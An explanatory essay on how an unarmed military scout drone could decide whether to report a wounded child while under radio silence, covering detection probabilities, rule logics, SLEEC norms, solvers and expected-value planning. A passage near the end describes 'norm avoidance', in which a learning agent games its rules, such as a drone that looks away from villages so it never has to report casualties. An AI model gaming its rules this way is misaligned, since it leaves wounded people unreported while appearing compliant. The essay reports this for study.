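If the drone flies over 5,000 still shapes, 100 are wounded people and 4,900 are logs, sacks, animals or people asleep. The detector raises 90 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so the probability that any one alarm is correct is 90 ÷ (90 + 98), or about 48%. The detector wrongly flags only 2% of the harmless shapes, but there are so many of them that false alarms still outnumber correct ones.

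Suppose the drone then checks each alarm with a second detector that has the same accuracy and makes mistakes independently of the first. The second detector confirms 81 of the 90 wounded people, but only about 2 of the 98 false alarms. The probability that a confirmed alarm is correct rises to 81 ÷ 83, or about 98%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds before any alarm are 1 to 49. Each independent alarm multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.02 = 45, because an alarm is 45 times as likely for a wounded person as for anything else. The result depends heavily on the starting odds, as these figures for the same detector show:

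| Share of still shapes that are wounded people | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 67% |
| 1 in 50 | 48% | 98% |
| 1 in 5 | 92% | 99.8% |

A commander often knows something about the odds that an area contains a casualty before the drone searches it. Those odds are much higher in a village shelled an hour ago than in an empty forest. If an engineer gives the drone one fixed figure for both places, it will accept too many false detections in the forest and reject too many real casualties in the village.

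Two looks through one camera are rarely independent. If the software mistakes a red coat over a log for a casualty, it will probably make the same mistake a second later, because the coat, the light, the lens and the training data are the same. Suppose that a second look through the same camera repeats 80% of the false alarms and 95% of the correct ones. About 78 false alarms and 86 correct ones remain, so the probability that an alarm is correct rises only from 48% to 52%. Wrongly treating the looks as independent would give a probability of 98%.

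A thermal camera, a different angle or a later pass makes the second look more independent, though not completely. A person asleep in a red coat is warm, human and still, and could be mistaken for a casualty on both cameras. A sign that distinguishes injury from sleep, such as a failure to react when the drone comes closer, adds more than another image. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) likewise recommends evidence from independent and diverse sources.

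The software in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* combines clues through a network of probabilities. Such a network lets engineers specify which clues share a cause, so that the program does not count the red coat twice. The program can also reach a conclusion when a sensor fails, although that conclusion should be less certain.

If the drone required two alarms, it would overlook 19 of every 100 wounded people instead of 10, so requiring two makes sense only for actions that put someone in danger. Marking a few seconds of video for the staff at base endangers nobody, so one alarm is enough, even when it is probably false. Devitt and colleagues describe the general principle that people may act under uncertainty once the evidence passes a threshold and doing nothing seems riskier than acting.

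### What the drone could do

Besides the three actions in the example, a drone with different equipment might warn friendly forces about to attack the area, drop supplies, or lead rescuers to the child.

| Action | What it requires | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Record and report later (A) | A camera, a memory and someone at base who acts on the recording | The child waits 65 minutes, and may have moved or died |
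| Report now (B) | A transmitter | The enemy may locate the drone and then look for the patrol |
| Stay and relay (C) | A transmitter and enough battery for another 25 minutes | Repeated signals, and an aircraft that attracts fire above the child |
| Warn others off an attack | A fast link to the people about to fire | The same as B, and the warning may come too late |
| Drop supplies | Cargo, a release mechanism and someone able to use the contents | The package may injure the child or look like a bomb |
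| Guide rescuers | A light, loudspeaker or written note, and someone willing to follow | The drone may lead people over mines or into enemy fire |

Warning others not to attack can matter more than any medical help. If the patrol's own artillery is about to shell the area, a late report is useless. Protocol I also requires those responsible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and they cannot take account of a child they do not know about. Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military forces harmed civilians. Human error caused the vast majority of these incidents, as when people missed signs that civilians were present or mistook them for fighters.

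The warning has to reach the crew that is about to fire, and an entry in a database may not be enough. In 2015 US forces attacked a hospital in Afghanistan run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, although the charity had reported its location and the building was on a list of places not to strike. Devitt and colleagues attribute such failures partly to strikes planned at short notice, which leave little time to consult the list. For the scout, this suggests asking before take-off whether anyone plans to fire into the area during the flight. If so, the order should name whom the drone must alert.

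### Whether aircraft can do more than report

Sparrow and colleagues distinguish three levels of rescue capacity for uncrewed naval systems. The lowest is recognising survivors and telling others where they are. The next is releasing life rafts or other supplies that keep people alive until help comes. The highest is taking survivors aboard. The researchers think only the lowest level is a plausible requirement for aircraft, and in 2017 they suspected that the highest was still beyond available technology even for ships.

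Practice in Ukraine has made part of this view outdated. In June 2022, near Izium, a Ukrainian drone crew saw a civilian couple whose car had come under Russian fire. The husband was badly wounded. The crew flew a note reading "Follow me" to his wife, who walked behind the drone to Ukrainian positions. He also survived, but she had to leave him behind. Guiding people by drone doesn't help those who can't move. A bleeding child may be unable to follow a drone, so the scout would need to find an adult nearby.

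Aircraft now deliver supplies as well. In 2025 a Ukrainian brigade used a heavy drone to bring an electric bicycle to a wounded soldier whom Russian forces had cut off near Siversk, and he escaped on it. As Rego notes, the same drone can drop a medical kit or a grenade. An army can therefore reasonably expect its larger drones to deliver supplies, even if Sparrow and colleagues were right not to demand this of all aircraft.

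A medical kit helps only if somebody can use it. A trained soldier can put a tourniquet on his own leg, but a frightened child of six probably cannot. A useful package for civilians would contain a few simple items and picture instructions, and ideally a parent or neighbour would open it. *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* (Peck, 2026) reports that DARPA is looking for robots that could drag wounded people to safety, inject drugs and form splints. Until such robots work, treatment depends on whoever is beside the child.

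Ground robots already reach the highest level. Rego reports that Ukrainian forces have used them to find their wounded and carry them across contested ground. In one case he cites, from February 2026, a robot helped save both a wounded Ukrainian soldier and a Russian prisoner. Such a robot could fetch the child without endangering medics, but somebody must first tell it where to go. The scout's report becomes more valuable when a machine can act on it in places too dangerous for an ambulance.

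Carrying people by air is less advanced. Rego mentions Grille, a German aircraft in development that is meant to transport casualties. Lifting power is improving quickly. According to DroneXL (2026), the winning drone in an August 2026 DARPA contest weighed about 13 kilograms and carried about 51, or 3.84 times its own weight. Drones in production lift no more than their own weight, and one large cargo model lifts about half its weight.

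Suppose a child and a light stretcher weigh 30 kilograms together. A drone that lifts 0.53 times its own weight, as that cargo model does, would have to weigh about 57 kilograms to carry them. At the contest ratio, it would have to weigh only about 8 kilograms. But the contest rewarded only lifting power, and a casualty also needs a smooth flight, shelter from the wind and a landing that does not worsen the injuries. Sparrow and colleagues' expectation is therefore still about right for a small scout, but too low for an army that also owns cargo drones and ground robots.

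### Linking surveillance to humanitarian organisations

If the enemy controls the ground, an aid organisation may be able to reach the child when the patrol's own medics cannot. But most existing channels carry information from aid workers to armies, not the other way. In Syria, for example, organisations email the positions of their hospitals and convoys to the United Nations humanitarian office, which forwards them to the warring parties without checking them. The forms can contain errors, which gives the parties an excuse to ignore them.

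A proposed replacement would give aid organisations a secure connection to the software that armies use to analyse surveillance. The software would check the sender's digital credentials and compare the reported position with images, intercepted calls and public sources. It would then confirm that the army had received the report. The army could also use the connection to warn aid workers about unexploded bombs. The connection is mainly meant to protect aid workers, but it could also carry the position of a wounded child.

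Devitt and colleagues propose a related network built on Whiteflag, a standard format for messages between armies, aid workers and others in a war. A shared digital ledger would record the messages so that nobody could later deny sending or receiving one. This would help an investigator find out when the army told somebody about the child. The proposal is at an early stage, and one of its authors helped to develop Whiteflag, so outside trials would be more persuasive than the paper's argument.

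In the example, both systems could help only after the drone has landed, because it is silent until then. If a clinic on the enemy's side of the front, ten minutes from the child, receives the child's position as soon as the drone returns, help arrives after 40 + 10 = 50 minutes instead of 65.

Aid organisations have good reasons to hesitate. Some forces attack hospitals on purpose, and a list of medical positions would help them do it. An organisation connected directly to one side's surveillance may also stop looking neutral to the other side, whose permission it needs to work. These concerns are weaker when the army only sends positions and receives nothing back, which is all the child's case requires.

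Armies object that an enemy might use the connection to break into their systems or feed them false information, for instance by registering an ammunition store as a clinic. Outgoing reports also reveal what an army can see. Anyone who intercepts a message giving the child's exact position and the time of the sighting learns where the drone was and when. The base could leave out the time and send no pictures. Giving only an approximate position would hide more, but the rescuers would have to search for longer.

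### The dangers of coming closer

Even if the drone never transmits, confirming the casualty carries some of the same risk of revealing the patrol as reporting it by radio. A drone that descends for a better picture, or circles for ten seconds to measure breathing, is easier to see and hear. An enemy who watches a scout turn back over an apparently empty field will wonder what it has found. A longer lens or a pass from farther away may be safer than a second look from directly overhead.

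The drone can also endanger the child by drawing attention. If enemy forces take its circling as a sign that soldiers are hiding nearby, they may shell the place where the child lies. This risk is highest under C, but it also arises when a drone drops supplies or leads people to the spot, since both involve flying low over a known position.

Many civilians now have reason to fear any drone they hear. In May 2025 the United Nations commission of inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian forces had killed nearly 150 civilians in drone attacks in and around the city of Kherson, and classified the killings as crimes against humanity. The operators could see their victims on live video, and they had also struck ambulances. Rego gives an estimate that drones cause 70% to 80% of injuries on both sides of the war. Hinck and colleagues mention an incident in the same war in which a drone dropped grenades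 on a soldier who appeared to be injured.

Someone who has lived through such attacks will not assume that a drone above a wounded child has come to help. The child may bleed faster from trying to crawl away. A neighbour who was about to carry the child indoors may stay hidden until the noise stops, and an ambulance crew may turn back. A falling medical kit looks much like a falling grenade. Painting the drone white would reassure few people, since an attacker could do the same. The scout is also not entitled to carry a red cross.

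A loudspeaker message in the local language might help, but only where people have had reason to trust such messages before. Otherwise the scout can help most by leaving after it confirms the casualty, so that people on the ground feel safe enough to reach the child.

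## Deciding by rules and priorities

A computer cannot carry out an order such as "report a badly wounded child unless that would seriously endanger the patrol" until engineers define every part of it precisely. They can write each duty as a formal rule and state which rule takes priority when two conflict. Lawyers and commanders can then read and debate the rules before the drone takes off.

### Why two simple rules give no instruction

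Deontic logic is the logic of what someone must, must not and may do. It uses three operators:

- O(p) means that p is obligatory.
- F(p) means that p is forbidden, which is the same as O(not p).
- P(p) means that p is permitted, or in other words not forbidden.

Aires and colleagues describe deontic logic in terms of "ideal" worlds, in which everyone complies with the rules. O(report) is true if the drone reports in every ideal version of the flight.

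The example case needs two rules:

1. If the drone sees a wounded person, O(report now).
2. If the drone is in the silent phase, F(transmit).

Both rules apply when the drone films the child. The drone cannot report now without transmitting, so Rule 1 also gives O(transmit), while Rule 2 gives O(not transmit). Standard deontic logic combines these into an obligation to both transmit and not transmit. This contradicts one of its axioms, which rules out impossible obligations.

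In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. A program that reasoned this way from conflicting duties to transmit and to stay silent could conclude that the drone must also land on the nearest roof. Dropping the axiom that duties never conflict doesn't prevent this. Together the two duties require an impossible act, and an impossible act logically implies every other act, so the drone would be obliged to do everything.

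A cruder program may not detect that a duty to report conflicts with an order not to transmit. If its rules don't specify that reporting requires transmitting, it treats the two as unrelated acts, and the drone's behavior may depend on which line of code runs first.

The law itself is not contradictory here, because it allows a justified delay, which Rule 1 leaves out.

### A fixed ranking

The simplest remedy is to rank the rules, so that a lower rule applies only where no higher rule conflicts with it.

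If Rule 1 ranks first, the drone always chooses B, the immediate message, even with an enemy receiver next to the patrol. This is stricter than the law, though engineers might call it "law first". If Rule 2 ranks first, the drone always chooses A and reports on return, even when the patrol has left the area and the law requires a prompt report.

The advantage of a fixed ranking is that everyone knows in advance what the drone will do. The patrol can plan around a drone that never transmits. But both rankings leave out how much danger the patrol is in, and the right choice depends mainly on that.

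### Rules with exceptions

A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule or a stated exception defeats it. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) gives the standard form of defeasible logic as a set of facts, a set of rules and a "superiority relation" that lists which rule beats which.

*Governing Governance* (2017) explains three types of rule. The conclusion of a strict rule is true whenever its conditions are, as in "if the drone reports now, it transmits". The conclusion of a defeasible rule is true unless another rule rebuts it. A defeater can only block a conclusion. For example, it could stop a single unconfirmed casualty alarm from obliging the drone to transmit, without forbidding a transmission.

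Guido Governatori, a computer scientist, and his colleagues extended this logic to obligations. To prove O(transmit), the program searches for a rule that supports it, collects every applicable rule for the opposite conclusion and checks that a stronger rule overrides each of them. If two rules of equal strength conflict, the program proves neither conclusion. This avoids a contradiction, but the drone has no instruction until somebody sets a priority.

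The following rules apply the policy from the earlier discussion of the patrol's safety and of wounded children as bait:

- r1: If the drone sees a casualty, O(transmit).
- r2: If the drone is in the silent phase, O(not transmit).
- r3: If it sees a casualty and the danger to the patrol is slight, O(transmit).
- r4: If it sees a casualty and the commander has warned of staged casualties, O(not transmit).

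The priorities are that r2 beats r1, r3 beats r2, and r4 beats r3. During the silent phase, the methods lead to these actions:

| What the drone knows | Mission first | Unqualified duty first | Rules with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is serious | A | B | A |
| The danger is slight | A | B | B |
| The danger is slight, but the commander has warned of staged casualties | A | B | A |
| Nothing about the danger | A | B | A |

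The last row matters most, because nobody in the example knows how likely the enemy is to find the patrol. These rules keep the drone silent when it has no information, since r3 requires evidence that the danger is slight. An engineer could just as reasonably have written "report, unless there is evidence that the danger is serious". That rule gives the same results when the danger is known, but it makes the drone transmit when nothing is known. The commander therefore has to decide what the drone should do without information, because otherwise the engineer will decide it unintentionally by how they word the rule.

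*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that earlier formalisations read "unless" as "or", which leads to inconsistencies when a rule has two exceptions. Suppose a commander orders a drone to "keep silent unless the danger is slight, unless the enemy is staging casualties", meaning that it may transmit only when the danger is slight and the enemy is not staging casualties. If an engineer turns this into "the drone is silent, or the danger is slight, or the enemy is staging casualties", a drone that transmits into an obvious trap complies. If the engineer instead writes two statements that must both hold, "silent or slight danger" and "silent or staged", the drone may transmit only when the danger is slight and the enemy is staging casualties.

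Speed is unlikely to be a problem. According to *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), a program can compute the conclusions of Governatori's logic in linear time, so doubling the size of the rule set roughly doubles the work. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) presents a similar calculus and proves that it resolves norm conflicts, including those that arise when people add exceptions or change their minds. Such a proof guarantees that the program will reach an answer, even if the priorities it was given are bad.

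### Prioritised reasons

The American philosopher John Horty treats rules as reasons with priorities. The child's wound is a reason to transmit, the silence order is a reason not to, and the stronger reason defeats the weaker. This works much like the rules above, but Horty also lets the program reason about the priorities themselves, and lets some facts remove a reason altogether instead of outweighing it.

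In the example, a message from the operator that the patrol has reached safety could be a reason to rank the child's wound above the silence order. The drone can receive messages, so the ranking could change in flight. But an enemy could also change it by forging such a message, so the drone would have to verify the sender.

Removing a reason is different from outweighing it. Suppose red mud on a drone's lens makes every figure look as though it is bleeding. An alarm is then no evidence of a wound, and the drone should disregard it entirely. If the drone instead treated the alarm as a weak reason to transmit, it would still transmit whenever no reason for silence applied.

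When neither reason is stronger, Horty's approach leaves two coherent courses of action. On one reading, the drone has both obligations, but the logic does not combine them into an obligation to do both, which would be impossible. This fits Marcus's view that the losing duty was a real duty. On another reading, the drone must only follow one course or the other, which gives it no guidance because it will either transmit or not anyway. Neither reading determines whether the drone should favor the child or the patrol.

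### Argument among stakeholders

The methods described so far assume that one authority sets the priorities. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes a program that works out an agreement among several parties.

In one example, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana where this is illegal. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. The family, the manufacturer and the legal system each supply rules. The program builds arguments from these rules and records which arguments attack which others. It accepts an argument only if it rejects every argument that attacks that one. Two coherent positions remain, one for calling the police and one against.

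The program chooses between them using a ranking of values with legality at the top and health at the bottom. Calling the police wins under one method of comparing the positions, but the two options tie under another. The outcome therefore depends on the ranking and the comparison method, both of which people have to supply.

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, reduce this dependence by ranking stakeholders only as a last resort. Their program first checks whether the arguments already settle the matter. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' rules to see whether their joint knowledge does. If that also fails, it applies rules about whose view takes precedence in the given situation.

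In the drone's case, the army's lawyer would argue for transmitting because the child needs care without delay, and the commander would argue against it because a signal could expose the patrol. These arguments attack each other. If the intelligence staff add that the patrol has already left, their argument defeats the commander's. No argument attacks theirs, so the program recommends transmitting.

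Combining rules might also settle the case. Suppose the lawyer's rule is "report unless this seriously endangers someone", and the intelligence staff's rule is "an enemy receiver within ten kilometres is a serious danger". Neither rule alone determines whether the drone should report, but the two together do when the position of a receiver is known.

The program stores the stakeholders' rules before the flight, so it suits a drone that can't contact them under radio silence. The program can also explain a recommendation by listing the arguments it accepted and rejected, which would help an investigator or the child's family. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that stakeholders must foresee the situations that matter and that ties remain possible.

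Another problem is that the commander can speak for the patrol, but the child has no representative unless the army appoints one. A medical officer or a lawyer could write rules on behalf of civilians. Otherwise, the program could produce an agreement that leaves out the child, who has the most to lose.

### Fallback duties

A drone that does not report now should report later. This sounds easy to add, but plain deontic logic handles it badly, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 with an example of the same form as this one:

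1. The drone ought to report now.
2. It ought to be the case that, if the drone reports now, it does not report again on landing, because a second report might send out a second team.
3. If the drone does not report now, it ought to report on landing.
4. The drone does not report now.

Statements 1 and 2 imply that the drone ought not to report on landing, while statements 3 and 4 imply that it ought to. All four are sensible together, yet the logic produces a contradiction.

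Governatori and his colleagues avoid this by writing such duties as a chain, in which each duty applies only if the one before it was not met. For the scout, the chain could be "report now; failing that, report at the first permitted moment; failing that, report on landing". If the danger justified the silence, there was no breach of the law for the late report to make up for, but the chain is programmed the same way.

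The middle step can save a lot of time. Suppose the patrol is safe 12 minutes after the sighting and the operator informs the drone. The drone then reports, and the medics arrive after 12 + 25 = 37 minutes instead of 65. This works only if the drone can identify the first permitted moment from a clock, its position on the route or a message. If the order is only "maintain radio silence", the drone has no condition to check.

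Fallback duties may lead a commander to treat a late report as being as good as an early one. The drone should therefore log the reason each time it uses a fallback.

### Arkin's governor and the limits of a veto

The best-known attempt to put the law of war into a drone's software is the ethical governor. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed it with US Army funding in the late 2000s. Arkin named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the machinery that carries it out, and checks every proposed attack.

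The governor first turns sensor data into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then tests the attack against prohibitions from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If the attack breaks none of them, the governor checks whether at least one rule requires an attack. If so, it searches for a weapon and a release position that keep expected civilian harm acceptable given the target's importance. If any test fails, it blocks the attack and reports the rule responsible.

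Arkin's team demonstrated a prototype in simulation, with invented figures for the weapons. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In the other, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a position from which the drone could release a 500-pound bomb without hitting either building, though the bomb might have killed the people in the taxi. The team assumed that the drone could identify targets accurately. Hyman, a science writer, quotes Arkin as saying he did not know whether the US Department of Defense would use the design.

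The governor would not help the child, because it acts only when the drone proposes an attack, and an unarmed scout never does. The design also treats doing nothing as the safe default, which works for prohibitions on attacking but not for a duty to help, which a party breaches by doing nothing. The governor did have obligations, but they were obligations to attack.

One line of the algorithm comes closer. It has the drone treat a surrendered or wounded target as a noncombatant and notify friendly forces to take the target prisoner. But neither demonstration covered this rule, and the algorithm has no provision for radio silence. If engineers added "transmit" to the list of prohibitions, they would recreate the "mission first" ranking, because the governor checks prohibitions before anything else.

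Some parts of the design would still be useful in a scout. The governor stored the law of war separately from the rules for a single mission, and two people had to approve any change to the stored law. In a scout, a commander in a hurry could then change the silence period but not delete the duty to report casualties.

### SLEEC rules

A newer body of work starts from what a machine should do, as well as what it should not. SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Its rules take the form "when something happens, then do this, unless a condition holds, in which case do that". A rule for the scout could read:

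- When the drone sees a wounded person, then report within one minute,
- unless radio silence is in force, in which case mark the footage,
- unless the danger to the patrol is slight, in which case report within one minute.

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) give priority to the last exception whose condition is true, so the order of the exceptions matters. If the drone is under radio silence and the danger is slight, the rule above makes it report, but if an engineer swaps the two exceptions, it stays silent. In their system, a rule can also set a deadline and specify what the machine must do if it misses that deadline, which is a convenient way to write a fallback duty.

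In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) set out a process for building machines that follow such norms. Developers list what the machine can sense and do, and write the rules with lawyers, ethicists and users. They then check the rules for conflicts, build the machine and verify that it complies. If a step fails and the developers cannot fix the problem, they do not deploy the machine. Calinescu and colleagues count this as a good outcome.

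Their example is a robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home. When the smoke alarm sounds, it must call the emergency services within two minutes. When it finds someone on the floor, it must call within four minutes if the person agrees, and otherwise must not call for four minutes. Each rule is reasonable alone, but if someone falls, refuses help and the smoke alarm then goes off, the robot must call and must not call. Shortening the ban to one minute resolves the conflict, because the robot then has at least a minute left to call.

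The check also showed that the robot would never call on behalf of an unconscious person, who cannot consent. The developers limited the ban to responsive people, so the robot needed a way to tell whether someone was responsive. A rule that let the scout report only people it had seen moving would have the same flaw, since the most badly wounded may lie still.

Correct rules can still fail if the rest of the software delays the response. In one candidate design, the robot finished fetching ingredients before it dealt with a fall, so it called for help after the four-minute limit. A scout could similarly miss a deadline if it finished its current search leg before processing a casualty alarm.

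### How solvers find conflicts before the flight

A set of 9 rules contains 36 pairs to check for conflicts, and a set of 100 contains 4,950. Many conflicts appear only when events happen in a particular order. Developers therefore use a solver, a program that looks for a sequence of events that meets a list of conditions or proves that none exists.

The solver can check, for example, whether a rule is redundant by looking for a sequence in which the machine breaks that rule but obeys all the others. If no such sequence exists, the other rules already cover that one. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) describes situational conflicts as dead ends, in which breaking a rule becomes inevitable.

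Deadlines often make it impossible to obey every rule. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) gives the example of a robot that must open a curtain within 30 minutes but is forbidden to open it during that time. The scout drone has a similar problem if it must report a casualty within 30 minutes but stay silent for 40. A 60-minute deadline makes the rules compatible, because the drone lands after 40 minutes and can report then. The solver can't determine whether a report within 60 minutes would be soon enough to help a bleeding child.

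A solver can also check whether the rules are enough to prevent a particular outcome. The developers describe the outcome, such as "the drone films a casualty, and nobody who could help ever learns of it", and the solver searches for a way to reach it without breaking any rule. The solver will find one if the drone must report to intelligence staff on landing and a secrecy rule stops them from telling the medics.

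Developers can also check whether the rules are too restrictive by listing tasks that the machine must still be able to do. The solver would then show, for example, whether the reporting rules made it impossible to complete any reconnaissance near a village.

*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) notes that people without technical training struggle with the counterexamples in solver output, and offers a tool that uses language models to help. A commander must understand the conflict to decide properly how to resolve it.

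### Results from 2025 and 2026

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these recent studies. Eight people, including two engineers, a doctor and specialists in law, ethics and psychology, wrote 233 rules. The solver found 40 problems in them, or about one for every six rules. These included redundant and insufficient rules as well as conflicts.

In a second test, four people from different professions resolved problems with an old and a new version of the tool. The new version, which showed only the relevant information, cut the average time for situational conflicts by about two fifths. Four people are too few for a reliable figure, and each worked on different cases with the two versions.

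Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, studied sensors that monitor a patient's health. The solver found that the system could not satisfy all its rules when a patient withdrew consent to outdoor monitoring already under way, because one rule required it to stop and another required it to continue. Two experts in software requirements and the system's engineer negotiated a solution. The engineer said that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function, so they agreed to keep collecting data but to anonymise it and change how the system transmits it.

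That may be a sensible compromise, but no patient took part, and the patient had asked for the monitoring to stop. The solver identified the conflict correctly, but people then settled it in a way that suited the system. Officers negotiating over the child and the patrol could easily do the same.

| System | Rules | Problems reported | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by eight experts (2025) | 233 | 40 of all kinds | None for the solver |
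| Home-care robot (2026) | 3 in the example | 1 conflict, 1 overly restrictive rule | None for the solver |
| Health sensors (2026) | No total given | 1 conflict described in detail | None for the solver |
| Rehabilitation robot (2026) | 9 | The study concerns enforcement during use | "Negligible" added running time |

De Sanctis and colleagues built the rehabilitation robot. A separate program monitors it and enforces the nine rules while it works, both in simulation and on a real robot. The rules don't cover severe physical problems, which are left to the robot's ordinary mission software. That would be risky for a scout, because a bleeding child is such an emergency and the solver checks only what is in the rules.

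None of the four studies involves a military drone, though Kolyakov and colleagues include a system for protecting forests. The check can run overnight before deployment, so a slow solver is less of a problem, but enforcement has to keep up with the drone in flight.

### What the rules leave to people

Every method described here, like any other design, needs someone to decide which duty takes priority. Critics can fairly say that the logic only restates that person's judgement, but writing the priority down lets others inspect it. A lawyer can object to "r2 beats r1" before the flight, which isn't possible when the priority is hidden in the order of a program's instructions. Calinescu and colleagues add that, besides better software, people need ways to negotiate which values come first and to decide when a rule set is complete enough.

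The legal wording is harder to handle because no sensor measures "as far as military considerations allow". Engineers have to replace the phrase with something the drone can check. They might let it transmit if the nearest known enemy receiver is more than ten kilometres away. But the enemy may have receivers that nobody knows about, and 9.9 kilometres is hardly more dangerous than 10.1. Fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, would let the drone treat the danger as rising gradually as the distance shrinks. The drone must still either transmit or stay silent, so somebody has to choose the level of danger at which it stops transmitting. Methods that put numbers on the danger also need such a threshold.

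The best reply is that the commander can interpret the phrase before take-off and give the drone the result, such as "silent until 14:20, then report casualties". This loses some flexibility, but it makes the commander name the military consideration and say how long it lasts.

Writing every exception by hand takes a lot of work, and rules of this kind work poorly when the effects of an action are uncertain. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) therefore pairs a rule-based adviser like Jiminy with an agent that learns by trial and error, and presents an algorithm that extracts the exceptions automatically. Alcaraz also identifies a danger he calls norm avoidance, in which the agent learns to game the rules. For example, a scout drone that lost points for interrupting its mission might learn to point its camera away from villages so that it never saw casualties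 it would have to report.

The hardest problem to solve is the case that nobody foresaw. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. Liao and colleagues reply that lawmakers cannot foresee everything either, and that people can amend a machine's rules as they amend the law. This is true, but an amendment made after someone is harmed can protect only people in later cases.

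Suppose the child is lying 20 metres from the patrol's hiding place. No enemy receiver is nearby, so the rules classify the danger as slight and the drone reports the child's position. The medics then drive straight to the patrol, in view of anyone watching the road. A default for unknown situations would not have helped, because the situation met every condition in the rule.

After such a case, the engineers could add a rule against reporting casualties close to the patrol. But the drone would then have to store the patrol's position, and an enemy who captured the drone might read it. The commander could instead give the drone several areas where it must delay reporting casualties, only one of which contains the patrol. Wounded people in the other areas would also wait longer for help, even though reporting them immediately might not have endangered anyone.

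## Deciding by weighing outcomes or by a language model

Engineers can also give the drone a planner, a program that compares the likely results of its possible actions. For each action, the planner multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. It then chooses the action with the highest total, known as its expected value. A planner can respond to small differences in danger, whereas a rule needs a cut-off such as ten kilometres. But somebody has to supply the probabilities and decide how good or bad each result is.

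When one choice leads to another, engineers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process, which lists the situations the drone could be in, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one situation to another. The solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every situation. A scout drone's policy might be to stay silent over the valley and transmit after crossing the ridge. The example with A, B and C involves only one choice, so a few lines of arithmetic are enough.

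### The three actions in numbers

Like all the numbers in the example, these are assumptions. C gives the child a better chance than B because the drone can redirect the medics if somebody moves the child.

| | A: report on return | B: one message now | C: stay and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's chance of survival | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Chance of exposing the patrol | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Expected deaths, if exposure kills one soldier on average | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
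| Expected deaths, if it kills two | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Expected deaths, if it kills all six | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

If every death counts equally, the total expected harm from an action is (1 − s) + e × d. Here s is the child's chance of survival, e is the chance that the enemy finds the patrol, and d is the average number of soldiers who would die if that happened.

C is narrowly the best action when d is 1, B is the best when d is 2, and C is the worst when d is 6. The best action switches from C to B at about 1.1 deaths, and no commander can predict the deaths in a firefight that precisely. The ranking is just as sensitive to the child's chance under C. With d at 1, lowering that chance from 0.70 to 0.68 raises the total to 0.42, which makes B the best action.

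The comparison between A and B is much more stable. With these survival figures, B has the lower total unless exposure would kill more than 30 soldiers, and there are only six. But if the message raised the child's chance of survival only from 0.30 to 0.35, and exposure would kill all six soldiers, B would total 0.71 and A would have the lower total.

The sums also apply only if the drone has found a wounded child. If the alarm has only a 48% chance of being correct, as in the earlier calculation for a single detector, the expected benefit of helping falls by about half, while the danger to the patrol stays the same. With d at 1, the totals become 0.34 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.24 for C, so B has the lowest total instead of C.

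### Three ways to include duties

Counting deaths leaves out the silence order, the promise to the patrol and the legal duty to the wounded. Engineers can add such duties as penalties, hard limits or a strict ranking of goals.

A penalty raises the total for any plan that breaks a rule. If breaking radio silence counts as 0.2 of a death, the totals with d at 1 are 0.70, 0.61 and 0.60, and the drone still chooses C. If it counts as 0.4, the totals are 0.70, 0.81 and 0.80, and the drone stays silent. The penalty may also count the same danger twice, because the order exists to protect the soldiers and the sum already includes their deaths. A penalty is easier to justify for something the sum omits, such as the damage to soldiers' trust when the army breaks a promise.

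A hard limit removes some actions before the comparison starts. If the commander allows at most a 5% chance of exposure, C is excluded and B is chosen for every value of d in the table. Ashton (2020), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, notes that such limits in machine learning typically come from concerns about physical safety, and considers the problems that arise when they come from the law.

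One such problem is deciding what the limit covers. If each message has an independent 1% chance of exposing the patrol, a drone that reports five wounded people on one flight has a 4.9% chance of exposing it, and a sixth report would raise that to 5.9%. Under a 5% limit for the whole flight, the drone could not immediately report the sixth person, even if that person was the most badly hurt.

Strict ordering compares actions on the first goal and uses the second only to break ties. It selects C if the child comes first and A if the patrol does. Schiehl (2023) used this method to train programs to play the arcade game Pac-Man. The programs put minimising penalties for breaking norms ahead of their other objectives, and they won most of their games.

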